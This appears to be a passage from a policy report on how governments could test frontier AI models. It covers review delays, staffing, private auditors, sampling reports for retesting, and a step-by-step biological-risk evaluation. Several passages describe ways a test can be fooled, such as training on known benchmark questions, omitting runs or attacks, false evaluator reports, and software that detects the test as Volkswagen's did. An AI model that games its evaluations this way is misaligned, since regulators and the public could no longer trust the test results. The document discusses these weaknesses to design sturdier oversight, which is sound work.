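METR estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The table shows how much the longest time horizon would grow during various delays if this rate continued.

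| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days | 3% |
| Longest access period under the American procedure | 30 days | 21% |
| Building the Zero Energy range | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| FDA drug review, 2024 median | 356 days | 9.5 times |
| EU drug approval, 2025 average | 421 days | 14 times |
| Certificate for a device and its quality system, typical notified body | 13 to 18 months | 12 to 32 times |

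METR's estimate comes largely from software tasks, so it may not apply to biology or persuasion. A model doesn't get more capable while it waits for a test, but by the end of a year-long review its developer would have several newer models, and a test designed at the start might be too easy for them. Drug reviewers don't have this problem, because the drug they assess will still be in use ten years later.

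A regulator could face long waits even if its tests were much shorter. Suppose three developers each finish a model every two months on average, at unpredictable times, and a single team needs about two weeks to test each one. The team can test two models a month, and an average of 1.5 arrive. By the formula, the average time from a model's arrival to its result is two months, the same as the average gap between one developer's releases.

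Real releases aren't random. Developers sometimes rush a release to answer a competitor, which would bunch arrivals and lengthen the wait. But they also know their plans in advance. If the three developers in this example booked evenly spaced slots and every test took exactly two weeks, no model would wait for another. Requiring advance notice of releases would therefore be a cheap way to shorten the wait, although developers would need some freedom to move a slot when training takes longer than planned.

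A release date also puts the tester under the kind of pressure the FDA's reviewers faced. If a worrying result appears on the last day of a four-day test, the tester has no time to repeat the test unless the developer agrees to delay the release.

### What automated evaluation can speed up

Running the model is seldom the slowest step in a cyber test. For Zero Energy, building the range took most of the time, and people still had to interpret the results afterwards.

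Software can help with some of this work. NIST has a similar problem with encryption products, and NCCoE's *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes a draft guide to speeding up submission and review. The guide proposes sending test evidence in a standard, structured format that software can process. An AI regulator could also require developers to submit test results in a common format, so that software could do the routine checks and officials could focus on unusual results.

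AI models might also help to build new tests, which is largely software work. METR finds that public models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the models that build tests improve as quickly as the models that take them, building a test could take a few weeks instead of five months. An expert would still have to check that the test measured a real danger and had no accidental shortcut. A model might also build a test with the same blind spots as the model it was meant to test.

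Judging the results is harder to automate. In the international network's multilingual tests, people still needed to check the automatic grading. Automation can lengthen the wait if it produces more results than people can judge. The office in the earlier example could review 12 models a month, so its backlog would grow every month if faster testing raised the number of models it received from 11.5 to 13.

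Before paying to automate anything, a regulator should record when each model enters and leaves every stage. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, kept similar records and found that its scientists weren't the main cause of the delay.

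## Dividing tests between a regulator and outside evaluators

Once a regulator knows which steps of testing take its staff longest, it can hand some of them to outsiders, but it also has to decide which steps are too dangerous or too secret to hand over. Stein and colleagues studied nine other high-risk fields and recommend that governments help run the most sensitive tests of a model and leave the routine work to private firms.

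### Nine industries and where AI fits among them

Eight of the nine cases are American. They cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

For each case, the researchers asked how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They call these four factors together "criticality". They also looked at how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. Most of the measures are crude. For example, they measured public attention by counting Google News results. They scored each factor 1, 2 or 3, and the table gives the average.

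| Field | Average score | Steps in which the public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 | Designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity at defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Designing only |
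| Securities ratings | 1.5 | Designing only |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Designing only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Designing only |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Not settled |

Governments do more of the work in the fields with higher scores. But the range for AI runs from just below power grids to above nuclear plants, so a government can't use the scores to decide which field's approach to copy. The choice depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is, and the researchers' advice applies only if policymakers share their view of the risks.

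They then propose three steps for choosing who runs a test, which a government can apply to each kind of test separately. The first is to ask whether the test is critical. If it is, a public body or an evaluator it appoints should run it. An evaluator chosen by the developer is acceptable only when people understand the risk well and the test is standard. The second is to ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms at this step. The third is to pick the type of tester that fits both answers.

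Applied to AI, this approach would directly involve public bodies in the adversarial tests that need grey-box or white-box access, use sensitive information or concern national security. Private firms would do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, while the government would accredit the firms and set quality standards. The split could change over time. According to Stein and colleagues, officials in aviation and health care learned enough from years of access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

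The study describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The researchers assume that an arrangement will work if the auditors' strengths match the industry's needs, which is plausible but needs testing. Aviation raises doubts about this assumption. It has the second-highest score and counts as a field with heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees approved most of the 737 MAX. A government that copied aviation because the scores matched would also copy that weakness.

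### How many people a public tester needs

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They divided the number of officials who audit each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative-AI market in 2024. The last column below gives the same calculation for a $100 billion market.

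| Industry used for comparison | Officials per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI market | Staff for a $100 billion AI market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 13.6 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Nuclear-plant cybersecurity | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |

A government that followed the aviation row would have to hire up to 2,700 more people when the market quadrupled, even if developers released no more models than before. Revenue grows mostly because more customers use the same model. Workers can make mistakes assembling each new aircraft, but all customers of an AI model use copies of the same model. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the size of the industry needn't match the demand for audits.

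The comparisons also have problems. The medical row divides staff by sales of all medical devices, about $185 billion. The nuclear row divides by American nuclear plants' estimated spending on cybersecurity, about $0.36 billion, which makes the staffing figure very large. (The appendix lists 36 officials for that market, which would be 100 per billion, not 66.7.) The aviation row counts 1,822 FAA employees but none of the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who made findings on the agency's behalf. So a 900-person regulator that worked like the FAA would still rely on the developer's engineers.

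It makes more sense to count models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the pace at one or two frontier training runs a year for each of a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models about every two months.

In the appendix to their Oxford study, Stein and colleagues report asking 11 people involved in AI auditing how many staff a thorough audit of one model would need within a few years if the risks proved serious. The 11 worked at developers, public bodies, universities and non-profits.

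| Work on one model | Staff | Time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing by subject experts | 10–100 | 1 month | 10–100 |
| Drawing out hidden abilities with deep access | 10–100 | 1 month | 10–100 |
| Judging the evidence | 3–20 | 1 month | 3–20 |
| Managing the project | 2–5 | 1 month | 2–5 |
| Total | | | 25–225 |

Dividing by 12 turns this into permanent jobs:

staff needed = models per year × person-months per model ÷ 12

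Testing the models of three developers that each release two a year would take between 13 and 113 full-time people. If each released a model every two months, it would take 38 to 338. These ranges are too wide, because the items are unlikely to all take the minimum time or all take the maximum. They also leave out the time needed to build new tests, and don't account for work on one model that should carry over to the next. The answers date from early 2024, so they don't allow for AI doing part of the work.

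A regulator that tests every release thoroughly itself could plausibly need hundreds of staff, while one that tests only the most capable models could manage with several dozen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions a proposal for 100 staff in the European AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. The unit had 36 when its enforcement powers took effect. The paper also notes that METR employs 30 people while working almost entirely on the risks from AI agents.

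The appendix also shows that following the study's advice on delegation saves a government little staff time. Benchmarks take at most about two person-months per model, and a governance audit takes about nine. The adversarial tests, which the researchers want public bodies to help run, can take 200 person-months. A government short of engineers has to get outside help with these tests or run fewer of them.

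### Private auditors and licensed regulators

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors most of the work, including the tests that need deep access, partly because they have doubts about government expertise. They also argue that governments already write the rules for AI, enforce them and use AI for national security, so adding testing would concentrate a lot of power in one place. The American testing centre makes this argument look stronger, since a single government was able to leave the public without the centre's reports.

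Brundage and colleagues propose that public authorities set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, and punish negligent audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects accounting firms. The new body would be a non-profit that needed government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

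They also define four "AI Assurance Levels", because "audited" can mean very different things. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out serious deception by the company. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, and recommend that the leading developers reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. A regulator that relies on private audits today therefore risks a dishonest developer fooling the auditor, as Volkswagen fooled the EPA.

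The plan's weak point is how evaluators are paid. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors depending on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts. Evaluators of frontier models would have even fewer clients to choose from. The paper recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't seek out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on alternative ways to pay for audits.

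*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further and proposes that private organisations do the regulating. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license several private regulators, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because any that failed to deliver the required outcome could lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that would have to buy these services.

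The proposal's main example is a test for biological weapons. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that attackers couldn't use a model to produce certain biological agents. The group would rely on judgement at first and add more specific requirements over time.

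Hadfield and Clark raise most of the objections themselves. If only two or three companies build a certain type of AI, there isn't enough business for several regulators to compete. Private regulators might help their customers cheat. Governments might underfund the supervision, as happened with the FAA and Boeing, and would still need their own technical experts to judge the private regulators' work.

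The small number of developers seems the most damaging of these for frontier models. The proposal saves effort when a government can supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With half a dozen frontier developers, the government would have about as many regulators to supervise as there are developers.

Outcomes are also hard to measure for frontier models. A government can count self-driving car accidents and see which private regulator's customers have too many. It can't use the number of attacks to judge a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, because there may be no attacks for years and then a terrible one. The expert group would have to judge the tests directly, which again requires skilled officials.

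The way the government pays private regulators also matters, because paying them only for catching unsafe companies can backfire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model private regulators that choose whether to invest in good testing, and companies that see this choice before deciding whether to cut corners. Good testing deters the companies from cutting corners, so a regulator that invests in it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

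The results are better when the government pays every private regulator except those that missed something they should have caught. The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than frontier AI has, but the problem with bounties doesn't depend on those numbers. Officials could avoid that problem by planting flaws and rewarding regulators for finding them, because there would always be something to find. But to withhold payment from regulators that missed something, the government has to discover what they missed, so someone must repeat some of their tests.

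### Public research centres and the design of tests

Federally funded research and development centres in the United States already do technical work for the government without selling to AI developers. They belong to universities or non-profits but work almost entirely for the agencies that sponsor them. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes giving them a role in the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

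Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings, cyber specialists and existing contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they have no financial reason to please a developer. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another assessor would take time and money but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable.

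These centres would protect well against capture by industry but poorly against political pressure. The Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be criticising its own customer. The extra review would also have to fit within the government's time with a model, which is at most 30 days. The centres would be more useful for checking the benchmarks in advance, when no developer is waiting.

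All of these proposals need someone to write good tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get them.

| Who writes the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute | Independence, and access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up outside evaluators |
| A public institute with contractors | Adds specialist knowledge while officials keep oversight | Takes effort to coordinate |
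| Outside groups with grants | Several groups can try new ideas and repeat each other's work | Officials have less control over quality |
| The developer | Expert and cheap | Has an interest in an easy test |

The memo's method is to identify who has the skills, secrets, money and model access to write a test, and then to choose among those candidates by speed and independence. Speed matters more when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. The choice also depends on whether the government could tell if a test didn't work. If it could, even a developer with a conflict of interest might be allowed to write the test.

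For a black-box test of cyber misuse, the memo suggests paying several outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to write some tests that officials can verify. Developer-written tests seem sensible for a fixed set of tasks, where an official can check that a capable model passes and a weak one fails. They are riskier for an open-ended search, because a developer can leave out an attack that would have worked and the test will still look complete. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria depend on facts about AI risk that researchers haven't established.

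The memo also suggests that a public institute could negotiate with the developer for access on an outside evaluator's behalf, so that the evaluator wouldn't have to keep the company happy to test its next model. This would work best for an institute that developers want to cooperate with or a regulator that can compel them.

### How many reports to retest

If outsiders run the tests, the regulator can repeat a sample of them, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Suppose it picks 10% of reports at random, and a retest exposes a false report 80% of the time. Each false report then has this chance of exposure:

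0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%

An evaluator that files ten false reports has about a 57% chance that the regulator exposes at least one, assuming that the checks are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^10 ≈ 0.57

That is a serious risk for someone who plans to cheat for years. But an evaluator tempted to cheat once, to keep an important client, has a 92% chance of getting away with it. To deter a single false report, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If G is the gain and F is the penalty:

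0.08 × F > G, so F > 12.5 × G

Deterring a false report that earned the evaluator $1 million would take a penalty of more than $12.5 million. If the evaluator also had to give back the $1 million, an extra $11.5 million would be enough. Many evaluators couldn't pay either amount, and raising a fine from $10 million to $100 million wouldn't further deter a small non-profit that either fine would bankrupt. Losing accreditation would also penalize an evaluator, but only by the value of its future work.

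It is usually better to raise the chance of exposure.

| Share of reports retested | Chance that a retest exposes a false report | Chance of exposure per false report | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 25 |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 6.25 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Any share | 0% | 0% | No penalty is enough |

The last row roughly describes the EPA's position with Volkswagen, whose software detected the standard tests. An AI regulator should therefore change the tasks, the wording or the computing budget when it repeats a test, and should not tell the evaluator beforehand which reports it will check.

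Retesting half the reports would be far too expensive for radio devices, but it is more realistic for frontier models because there are so few. If three developers together released 18 models a year, each with one biological-risk report, a 10% sample would mean fewer than two retests a year, and an evaluator might go several years without a check. The regulator could instead retest nine reports a year, and save money by repeating only the parts of each that mattered most to its conclusion.

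A failed retest doesn't prove that the evaluator cheated. Suppose that 5 of 100 reports are false and the regulator retests 10% of them all. If a retest exposes a false report 80% of the time and wrongly contradicts an honest one 5% of the time, the regulator will on average expose 0.4 false reports and contradict 0.475 honest ones. More than half of the contradicted reports will then be honest. In AI, honest disagreement could be more common than 5%, because small differences in set-up change the results. When a retest contradicts a report, officials should therefore read the evaluator's records, and they should reserve the penalty for made-up results, hidden runs or work that the evaluator falsely claimed to have done.

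### One biological-risk evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and the regulator wants to know whether the model would help someone with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus. The regulator has a legal right to access the model and can call on a public institute with its own evaluation engineers. It could divide the work with outside evaluators as follows.

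| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat and decide what result would be unacceptable | The regulator, advised by government biosecurity specialists | This is a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and it may depend on secret intelligence |
| Write the unclassified tasks and the marking guide | Working virologists and an evaluator appointed by the regulator | Most of this knowledge is outside government, and little of it is secret |
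| Write any tasks that use classified knowledge | The public institute | Its staff can hold security clearances |
| Supply the model, a version without safeguards and all earlier test results | The developer | Nobody else has them |
| Run the standard question sets | The developer's staff, who hand over every answer | This is cheap, can start before training ends and is easy to repeat |
| Try to draw out the model's full ability | The public institute, with engineers from the appointed evaluator | The result depends on effort and could contain dangerous instructions |
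| Measure how much the model helps real people | A university or non-profit with a public grant | The study needs volunteers and laboratory supervision, and takes too long for institute staff to run before each release |
| Judge the evidence | The regulator's own staff, with virologists advising | The regulator has to answer for the decision |
| Repeat part of the work | A team that took no part in the original test | It has no reason to protect the first result |

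Stein and colleagues would let a private firm run the question sets. The developer can run them sooner, and the risk is small if the regulator holds back some of the questions and asks them through its own access to the model. A large gap between the developer's score and the regulator's would suggest that the developer had trained the model on the questions it knew about, or had left out some runs.

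Whoever writes the tasks should also help mark the answers, with more say over the scoring than Kenya's institute had in the international network's test of AI agents. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content to a test and setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Here the regulator should set the rules, but the virologists should read a sample of the marked answers, because an engineer could easily give full marks to a confidently written laboratory protocol that would never work.

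The study of real people would take longer than the few days or weeks before a release, so the university could run it on the developer's previous model. If the new model then did much better on the same tasks, officials could assume it would help people at least as much, and probably more. This would be an estimate, since a higher score on written tasks doesn't always mean more help in a laboratory.

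The proposals disagree most about who should draw out the model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues would have an accredited private auditor do it. In a country whose institute has only a handful of engineers, that may be the only way to get it done well, and the regulator should then appoint and pay the auditor itself. At least one official should work alongside the auditor's team. Otherwise nobody in government would be able to tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a half-hearted test.

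The judges should receive records of failed attempts as well as scores, and should write down any disagreement among the virologists. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, they can ask for more testing, provided the law or an agreement with the developer allows a delay.

Another country's institute would be a good choice to run the repeat test, using only the unclassified tasks. It should run some of them again after release, on an ordinary customer account. Those results won't match the ones from the version without safeguards, but they can show whether the product has the protections the developer described.
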